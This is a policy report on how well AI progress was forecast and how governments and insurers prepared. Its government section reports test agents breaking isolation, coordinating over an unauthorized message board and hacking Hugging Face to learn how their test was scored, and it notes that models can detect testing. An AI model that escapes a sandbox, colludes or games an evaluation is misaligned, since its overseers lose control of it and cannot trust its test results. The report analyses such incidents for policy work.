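| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

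The last row shows the largest miss. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) used one of the Millennium Prize Problems as its example of a major problem. These are a famous set with a $1 million reward for each solution. The paper reported in November 2025 that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Ten months later OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

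Todd blames two mistakes for his underestimates of AI progress. AI began improving faster in 2024, but he was unsure this would last, so he placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small, although on a steady exponential trend it takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. The second mistake resembles the exponential growth bias that psychologists find in laboratory experiments.

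Todd argued in March 2025 that AI might match people at most work by 2030, so he may be inclined to notice forecasts that underestimated the pace of AI progress. But the panel's forecasts are public, and he includes one of his own forecasts, $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, that may be too high.

A less distinguished group did better on some of the same questions. Around the start of 2025, 421 volunteers, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, forecast where AI would be at the end of that year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the group's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The group was also almost exactly right about a test of machine learning research, but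 was seven points too high on a programming test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

The evidence for a good one-year forecast was public by early 2025. But a ministry would have had trouble recognizing it, because the people who read it correctly were young enthusiasts with weaker credentials than the superforecasters.

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research and far surpassing human ability within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed. They later revised this to about 75%, which means a step the scenario placed a year away would take 16 months. Their error was still much smaller than that of the researchers who expected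 to wait until 2054.

### How fast the trend moved

Scores on FrontierMath rose so fast that forecasters had little time to correct themselves. The best models scored under 2% when the test appeared in 2024, 19% in January 2025, and 88% by mid-2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that people could solve in full, rose even faster. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, leading models scored under 1% when it launched the test in March 2026. By November, the best score on the standard setup was 70%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

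A test that goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved within two years is a poor basis for long-range planning. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wanted a measure that would stay useful for longer. They timed skilled people on 170 software and research tasks, then found the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This length, the model's *time horizon*, grew from a few seconds in 2019 to about half an hour in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months.

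METR's trend resembles the trends that Farmer and Lafond used to forecast solar panel costs, and it gave organizations a simple rule for projecting the next few years. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, with clear goals and complete information, and an 80% success rate is too low for many jobs.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's forecast followed the trend. The median expert expected the longest time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, almost exactly what doubling every seven months would give. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR measured a new model from Anthropic at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

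Experts had applied the published trend correctly to the rest of 2026, but the trend itself had sped up. Their longer-range forecasts did not follow even the old trend. Growing from 1.5 to 8 hours takes about 2.4 doublings, or 17 months at the old rate, which would mean September 2027, but the median expert put an even chance on 2030. Some may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but an organization that planned around 2030 was assuming one, perhaps without realizing it.

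Few forecasters expected a large acceleration. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%.

### What official reports told governments

The main findings of forecasting surveys reached ministers through two official assessments, so ministers did not need to follow the surveys themselves. The first was the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led it. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers.

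In that edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR's trend continued, AI would complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. They also cited a survey in which experts gave an even chance that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. These projections were conservative. By the middle of 2026, a few months after the report came out in February, AI had passed 75% on FrontierMath and reached a three-hour time horizon.

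Bengio and colleagues also presented four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. They called all four plausible and found little agreement among experts about which was most likely. This was honest about the uncertainty, but it also let reluctant officials choose the scenario that required the least work. Bengio and colleagues recommended planning for several scenarios at once.

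The second assessment was the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July by a panel of scientists that the General Assembly had established in 2025. It cited a doubling time of four to seven months for software tasks and warned that AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. It also described an *evidence dilemma*, in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists, acting may no longer help. "We can no longer say we did not know," Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch, according to UN News (2026).

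Guterres was right about the pace of AI progress. It is less clear that governments knew how that progress would affect their own services, because the panel also warned that test scores can mislead. Models sometimes memorize answers, and some can tell when researchers are testing them. Most governments, including many in rich countries, also lack staff who can judge the most advanced models.

### The argument that effects will spread slowly

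The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for expecting gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. They argue that invention can be fast, but that the later stages are limited by how quickly people and institutions can change. Factories, for instance, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

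Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use it widely. In one study, AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect from AI on national income or employment by now.

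People often cite self-driving cars as a warning against trusting impressive demonstrations. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have fully self-driving cars carrying ride-hailing passengers by 2021, but it did not. Bengio and colleagues cite experts who still expect only limited use of such vehicles in 2030. A car that drives well on most roads still needs a driver until it can handle rare situations, which can take longer to solve than all the earlier problems.

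Prominent people have made similar mistakes about AI in general. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks well-known predictions, had graded five by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the most publicized predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and counts those that come true late as misses. The one correct prediction was of the Olympiad gold medal, which careful forecasters had considered very unlikely.

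Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker when applied to the number of people using AI. The UN panel notes that the web took about 15 years to reach a billion users, while over a billion people already use conversational AI every week. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that using a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganizing a hospital around one.

If AI's effects spread slowly because institutions take years to adapt, an organization has reason to start preparing early rather than wait. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to build resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, while the outcome is uncertain.

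### Capability, use and harm

People who disagree about whether advanced AI was foreseeable often mix up what AI can do, how much people use it, and how much damage it causes. Capability was the easiest to forecast because it was measured regularly and anyone could extend the trend. Most forecasters still underestimated progress, and their errors were larger for events with no earlier measurements, such as solving a famous mathematical problem.

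AI use was harder to forecast. The 421 volunteers who were nearly right about FrontierMath expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Companies and individuals paid for AI sooner than even enthusiasts expected, while the wider economy changed about as little as most forecasters had predicted.

Of the three, harm matters most for preparedness and had the least data behind it. OpenAI rates the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The volunteers gave a 30% chance that it would raise this rating from medium to high in 2025, and it did. They thought it was more likely than not to raise its ratings for cybersecurity and for AI acting independently, and it raised both. But these ratings are the company's judgments of what its models could make possible,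 and they don't measure how many attacks happened.

Evidence on AI's effect on jobs is also mixed. The UN panel cites research that found employment fell by about 15% in relative terms among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. The difference suggests that the damage depends partly on a country's institutions, which a forecast of AI's abilities does not account for.

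In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. An organization therefore cannot decide how much to prepare by copying the most accurate forecasters' views on catastrophe. It can use the capability trend to judge how soon a danger might become possible, and compare that date with the time it needs to prepare.

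## Governments and advanced AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test and believed each was isolated. In August, the evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Most seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a *New York Times* investigation cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

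The break-in shows how prepared governments were for an event of a kind that scientists had already warned them about.

### Warnings, responses and delays

Britain, the United States, the European Union and China signed a declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. The delays below are in calendar months, counted for all four governments from the date of the declaration and from the date of the break-in.

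| Government | Warning | Response | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | AI Safety Institute founded, November 2023 | 0 |
| UK | MPs report that the institute cannot test some models, May 2024 | No legal right of access by November 2026 | 30, still open |
| UK | Break-in, July 2026 | Commons committee asks for new powers, November 2026 | 4, no new powers yet |
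| US | Bletchley declaration | Federal order making developers report safety tests, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 0 |
| US | Bletchley declaration | California law on reporting incidents takes effect, January 2026 | 26 |
| US | Break-in | Voluntary accord, September 2026, with first deadlines in December | 2, then 5 |
| EU | Bletchley declaration | AI Act in force, August 2024, with power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models from August 2026 | 9, then 33 |
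| EU | Break-in | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October 2026 | 3 |
| China | Bletchley declaration | Rules on public generative AI already in force since August 2023; AI added to the national emergency plan, February 2025 | 0, then 15 |

The zeros in the table make the governments look better than they should, because Britain and the United States had prepared their announcements for the summit and China had written its rules mainly to control what chatbots tell the public. The table also mixes promises with laws, which differ greatly in what they let a government do.

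### Promises from the companies

Governments quickly obtained promises from AI developers. In July 2023, seven companies promised President Biden that they would let outsiders test their models before release. At the Bletchley summit, developers agreed to submit new models to Britain's AI Safety Institute. Six months later, the institute could not access some of them, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, said in comments published by wired-gov that the next government should name any developer that refused access.

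On September 29, 2026, President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it, agreeing to four layers of control, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but in practice it is voluntary. Four of the six signatories had also made the 2023 promises.

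The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published these, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- **By December 31, 2026,** each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027,** each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

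Deadlines helped with the year 2000 problem, when agencies had to finish and test their repairs by a set date. An AI company, however, can meet its December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, who has no deadline for finishing the audit. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves.

### Legal powers

The EU has the strongest legal powers over the companies that build general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate their models, restrict access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

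A week earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), most of these duties now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. These are delays of 16 and 12 months. Legislators postponed the duties largely because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The postponement did not affect the makers of general-purpose models.

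Britain has no comparable law. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. Three of them would have mattered in July:

- **Access.** The government cannot compel a company to let it examine a model before release.
- **Incident reporting.** A company whose AI escapes a test has no specific duty to tell the government.
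- **Power to stop.** Ministers cannot restrict or halt the use of a dangerous model.

The committee also found too few controls on what companies do with a model internally before releasing it. The gap extends beyond Britain to the EU and China, which acted early. Their rules mainly cover products offered to the public and were not written for accidents during testing, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents. In October, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. China's 2023 rules exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public.

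### Staff and tested plans

The MPs on the committee consider Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, an internationally recognized center of expertise. But it is not a regulator, and it depends on AI companies' goodwill. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. If it pressed a company too hard, it could lose access to that company's next model.

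Tested plans are the rarest kind of preparedness. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran a discussion exercise about an AI security incident with other agencies and companies. China's emergency plan mentions AI, but that does not show that officials have rehearsed for an AI emergency. None of the four governments appears to have published the results of an exercise about AI agents that escape their developer's control. The US pandemic exercise of 2019 revealed confusion about who was in charge, and an AI exercise might reveal similar confusion.

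### After the break-in

Members of Congress reacted within days. A House bill dated July 23 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). On September 3, two other House members announced a bill on security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). A week later, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI (Solender and Curi, 2026).

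Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would have given companies a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have asked for proof of compliance, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would have let Washington block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

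By September 29 the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said there was no bipartisan agreement and that a committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The companies signed the accord at the White House the same day. At a Senate hearing the next day, which OpenAI's chief executive declined to attend, Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause. A law professor told senators that existing laws might already offer some remedies (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). California is testing this in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on November 16 over the attack, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

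British ministers were more cautious. On September 4 Chi Onwurah, who now chairs the science committee, asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On September 23 Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the business committee's chair that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but his letter contained no new measures. The business committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on October 13 and published its report five weeks later.

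The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg story that Reuters reported on December 4. The investigations would begin about five months after the break-in, under powers the Commission already had.

### Why governments had not done more

Ignorance is the easiest explanation to rule out for governments' underreaction to advanced AI. In January 2025 Peter Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, sent Onwurah the *International AI Safety Report* with a letter that opened by praising Kyle's new plan to use AI for economic growth. The plan went ahead even though Kyle had received the report's warning.

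The letter supports a different explanation, a deliberate choice to favor growth. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the British approach in the same way, though it credits the government with important steps on national security. In the United States, officials set up a task force to carry out the administration's AI policy. One aim was to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

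There is an economic argument for this choice. The business committee cites OECD estimates that imply AI could add up to £38 billion to British output each year, leaving the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. If new rules delayed the entire gain by a year, output would be about £38 billion lower each year, or £380 billion over the decade. A minister who expected this would be right to reject almost any rule. But the committee's proposals mostly concern a small number of developers, and requiring OpenAI to report an escape would not stop a British hospital from buying software. If the rules delayed 1% of the gain by a year, the loss over the decade would be £3.8 billion. The committee also argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, in which case some rules would increase growth.

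Governments may instead have been waiting for better information. Rough (2026) points out in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that experts disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. This disagreement is a reason to delay expensive restrictions, but it is also a reason to collect information. Yet Britain did not require companies to report incidents, and Trump revoked the federal order that had made developers report their safety tests. A government that was waiting to learn more would probably have introduced reporting requirements first. The best counterargument is that Britain's institute learned a good deal through voluntary cooperation, and that compulsion might have lost it the companies' goodwill.

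The evidence on lobbying is thin. Onwurah called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. Her letter does not show that this changed any policy. The companies also want different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down and called the accord only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. A company could also lobby for strict rules to burden its rivals. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) treated *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, as one of its main concerns.

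Lack of expertise does not explain the differences between governments. Britain has one of the best AI testing institutes but no specific powers over the most capable models. Shortages of expertise and money may matter more in ordinary regulators. In 2024 the Commons science committee complained that the extra money for them was too little for the task, especially compared with the leading developers' revenues in Britain alone.

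Rivalry with China mainly explains American caution about regulating AI. At the September hearing, senators split over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead. In a June 2026 Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer observed that the United States fears falling behind China while Britain fears impeding growth. But China regulated public generative AI before any of the other three governments had a law for it, so competing for the lead does not prevent a country from making rules. Britain has a related problem because most advanced models come from companies based in the United States and China, but it could still set conditions for selling in Britain, as the EU does for its market.

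Overall, the record fits a deliberate preference for growth, reinforced in Washington by fear of China. That preference explains why governments did not restrict AI development, but not why they neglected cheap measures that would barely slow it, such as protecting whistleblowers, requiring incident reports and deciding who is in charge during an emergency. Britain and the US federal government underreacted on these measures, because they already had the warnings and had little to gain by waiting.

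### The case that early rules would have been worse

Some people think governments were right not to legislate sooner. In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee argued that British policy focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety and should give more weight to opportunities (SCL, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report*, 2024). It warned that Britain would otherwise come to depend on foreign companies for a critical technology. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in September 2024, partly because he thought that covering only the largest models would give the public a false sense of security. In 2025 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, called on the EU to pause its rules for high-risk AI until their drawbacks were better understood.

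The argument against legislating early is that legislators who act before they understand a technology will regulate the wrong thing. Companies then spend money complying, large firms cope better than small ones, and the rule is hard to remove. The best evidence comes from Europe, where the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, with no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add those during negotiations, and later postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the standards were not ready. A British law written in 2023 might well have regulated chatbots and overlooked AI agents escaping from a test.

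However, some rules become outdated faster than others. A list of high-risk uses needs revising whenever people find new uses, but the right to inspect a model or demand an incident report depends much less on what the model can do. Europe also corrected its mistakes fairly quickly, as the amendment took eight months from proposal to law.

The argument for delay also leaves out lead time. EU negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, and the power to enforce them took effect 32 months later, in August 2026. A government that reached political agreement in July 2026 and moved at the same pace would have similar powers in March 2029. Britain could legislate faster than 27 countries acting together, but it would still need inspectors, procedures and probably some court rulings before a new power was of much use.

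The Lords committee also told the government to "prepare quickly" and warned that ministers could not wait a decade for the courts to settle legal questions.

### Which explanations from firms apply

The theory of limited attention best fits how governments have responded to advanced AI. On July 8, 2026, ministers gave evidence to the business committee's inquiry into AI and the workforce (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). By October the committee had opened a long-term inquiry that included safety, and its announcement mentioned whistleblowers, resignations and warnings from security officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). In Washington, senators worked on their safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned over safety fears, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks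 fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The election calendar then left little time to pass the bill.

These people may have changed their minds because they learned something from the break-in, which would be sensible. But that cannot explain Britain's problem with access to models. MPs described that problem in May 2024, and it could be understood without anything that happened in July 2026.

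Henderson and Clark's theory of divided responsibility also fits governments. It concerns firms in which each department understands its own part and nobody watches how the parts interact. The human rights committee found that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but that no single body coordinates them. An agent that escapes from a laboratory in one country and breaks into a company's computers raises questions of research safety, computer crime and national security at once. The US task force may reduce this problem. The director of national intelligence chairs it, and it adopted its charter in October 2026, according to Gold.

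Preemption theory holds that firms invest early to keep rivals out. In the same way, fear that China will take the lead makes American officials want to develop AI faster. But it gives them no similar reason to prepare for accidents, because a rival cannot win a market by having better emergency plans. The replacement effect hardly applies, since the governments hope for new income from AI and have no old AI profits to protect.

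The evidence for rigidity under threat is mixed. After the break-in, the White House returned to a familiar method, voluntary promises from companies, much as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that people under threat will consult fewer sources, and legislators in both countries instead called former employees, academics and companies to testify.

If limited attention is the main cause of delay, interest should fade with time after the break-in, as flood insurance sales did after Hurricane Katrina. The White House task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its findings should arrive in early 2027. Britain will hold the G20 presidency that year, and the business committee has asked for evidence on how to use the presidency to secure an international convention on AI safety.

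## Insurers and AI

Insurers have stronger reasons than governments to prepare for AI, because their business is estimating new dangers and they lose money when they get one wrong. They have also faced a similar problem before, when hacking led to large claims under policies that did not mention cyberattacks.

### Lessons from NotPetya

A policy provides *silent coverage* when it neither explicitly includes nor excludes a new kind of loss. For example, a property policy may cover damage to equipment and data without mentioning hackers. If hackers wipe a factory's computers, the owner can claim for the damage, even though the insurer never charged for that risk.

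Lloyd's of London, a market in which many separate syndicates sell insurance, noticed the problem fairly early. In *Cyber Risks & Exposures* (2014), it changed how it monitored cyber risks and announced a review of how such losses could add up across policies. Insurers' past losses gave them little reason to hurry. In *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, Verisk, which supplies insurers with data, lists ten computer attacks from 1999 to 2007 that together did more than $100 billion of damage, but none cost insurers a significant amount.

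In June 2017 the Russian government released NotPetya, malware that destroyed data at hundreds of organizations in dozens of countries. It caused an estimated $10 billion in damage (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). Insured losses passed $3 billion, about 90% of them under silent coverage (Evans, 2018, *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber*). The drug maker Merck accounted for about two-thirds of the insured losses. Most of its 30 insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) refused to pay because its policies excluded acts of war (Insurance Journal, 2019). Merck sued, claiming $1.3 billion, and an appeals court ruled in its favor in 2023, almost six years after the attack.

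Reuters (2019) reported that in January 2019 Britain's insurance regulator told insurers to plan how to reduce their unintended exposure to cyber losses. That July, Lloyd's (2019) announced that every policy would have to make clear whether it covered such losses, starting with property policies from January 1, 2020.

That was five years after the 2014 bulletin. Insurers that had seen the danger in 2014 underreacted. They could have acted sooner, because changing a policy's wording is cheap and most business policies come up for renewal every year. But an insurer that had moved alone in 2014 might have lost customers to its rivals. Buyers were furious when property insurers began filing cyber exclusions after NotPetya, according to Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?*

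### Exclusions for AI

In 2024 fraudsters imitated a finance chief's face and voice in a video call and stole $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that a specialized policy may pay for the response to a fake video, but whether an insurer replaces the stolen money depends on the wording of crime policies that did not anticipate AI, a problem known as silent coverage.

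Verisk also writes the standard forms on which most US insurers base their general liability policies, which pay when a business harms other people or their property. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional exclusions that Verisk introduced in January 2026 for harm "arising out of" generative AI.

| Form | Type of policy | Cover it removes |
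|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

If a shop's chatbot gave a customer wrong instructions for a heater and the customer's house burned down, CG 40 47 would remove the shop's coverage for the fire, but CG 40 48 would not.

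According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content or responses. If an engineer uses a chatbot to check a calculation and a beam later fails, an insurer could argue that the damage arose out of generative AI. Leung and colleagues listed 55 ways AI can cause a loss. They found that the wording of CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 directly captures only three, but warn that a broad reading would capture many more.

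The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, by anyone. Leung and colleagues count 39 of their 55 kinds of loss as falling under it.

### Filing an exclusion is not the same as using it

US insurers generally file new policy wording with state regulators before they use it. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers all asked to exclude AI from coverage, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, and regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests. But insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved. AIG told the *Financial Times* that it "has no plans to implement them at this time" (quoted in the blog Smart Insurance AI, 2026).

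George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's exclusions immediately. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, said he did not know how many had. In September a think-tank study found that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI and that the market had no clear standard (Rosanes 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). But by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies (Lucas 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*).

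The figures from Leung and colleagues seem to show a less silent market, but they count what insurers offer, not what customers have bought. The study compared 55 kinds of loss with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where public documents were enough to tell, the items covered the loss in 52.7% of cases, were silent in 27.5% and excluded it in 19.7%. Fourteen of the 26 items are specialized AI products, and one with fifty customers counts as much as a standard policy with a million.

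The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, estimated in July that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI was in silent coverage and largely unpriced, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC benefits if insurers and their customers worry about silent policies, so its estimate warrants some caution, but it is consistent with the think-tank's finding.

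### When one failure hits every policy

Insurers worry more about *correlated loss*, in which one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once, than about a single very large AI claim. Many businesses rely on the same few AI models, so a fault in one could cause thousands of claims.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a 1 million loss. Expected losses are 10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about 3 million, and a reserve of 20 million covers every claim in more than 99.8% of years.

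If all the losses instead come from one shared model with a 1% chance of failing each year, the expected total is still 10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99% of years and owes 1 billion in the other 1%. The 20 million it set aside would cover 2% of that.

Selling more policies does not reduce an insurer's risk when the policies all depend on a shared model. With 2,000 independent policies, the standard deviation falls from 31% to 22% of the expected loss. With a shared model, the chance of disaster stays at 1% and the resulting loss doubles to 2 billion.

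It also becomes hard to charge a price customers will accept. If investors want 8% a year for putting their money at risk, setting aside 20 million costs 1,600 per policy, for a premium of about 11,600. Setting aside 1 billion costs 80,000 per policy, for a premium of about 90,000, and few customers would pay that to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1 million. A large reinsurer could charge less, because the same money could also back its cover for hurricanes and earthquakes, which are unlikely to happen in the same year as an AI failure.

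Real cases lie somewhere in between, which makes the danger hard to notice. Suppose that, of each policy's 1% risk, 0.9 points are independent of the other policies and 0.1 points come from the shared model. In 99.9% of years the insurer sees about nine claims instead of ten, and its records give no sign of the billion it could owe. Over 30 years there is a 97% chance that the shared failure never happens, in which case the business looks safe and profitable throughout.

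Insurers already handle correlated losses from hurricanes, partly through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a storm of a given strength strikes. Leung and colleagues explain that there is no agreed measure, like wind speed, for the severity of an AI event. An outage at an AI company might cause few insured losses, while a subtle fault might cause many without any outage. They found no product on the public market that covers AI losses accumulating across many insurers.

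*Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, in Insurance Business, describes a scenario from AIUC's July report with $100 billion of losses and notes that it is not a forecast. The NotPetya cyberattack, which cost insurers about $3 billion, is a more useful guide to what can happen.

### Insurance that covers AI

A small market sells policies that cover AI explicitly:

- Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has since 2018 backed the guarantees that AI suppliers give customers about how well their systems will perform. It limits what it will pay on each guarantee.
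- Armilla has sold AI liability policies with the backing of Lloyd's insurers since April 2025, and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026.
- Testudo, which started in January 2026, covers companies that use other firms' generative AI, for example against claims of defamation or copyright infringement. When it announced its plans, it refused to insure AI developers or companies that customize their models.

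Established insurers supply much of the capital behind the newcomers' policies. This division of work makes sense if designing AI policies takes new skills, while capital and licenses take decades to build up. Similarly, in the CAT scanner market, GE's sales and service network was worth more than EMI's invention of the scanner.

These products are small, with limits of $2 million to $50 million, and they do not closely match the harm that AI has done so far. Seven products covered *model drift*, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but a companion study that Leung and colleagues cite found no such incidents among the 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents it examined from 2024 to 2026. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent kind of incident. Underreporting may explain some of this mismatch, since a company whose forecasts slowly get worse is unlikely to make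 the news.

*Businesses Want to Insure Against AI Risks as Adoption Soars* (Risk & Insurance, 2025) reports a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, in which more than 90% said they wanted cover for generative AI and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Stated interest may not lead to purchases, however. Interest in the survey was also higher among heavy users of AI and firms that had already had a serious incident. If mainly these firms buy cover, claims will be above average and premiums will rise, driving away safer customers.

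### Brokers' objections and insurers' replies

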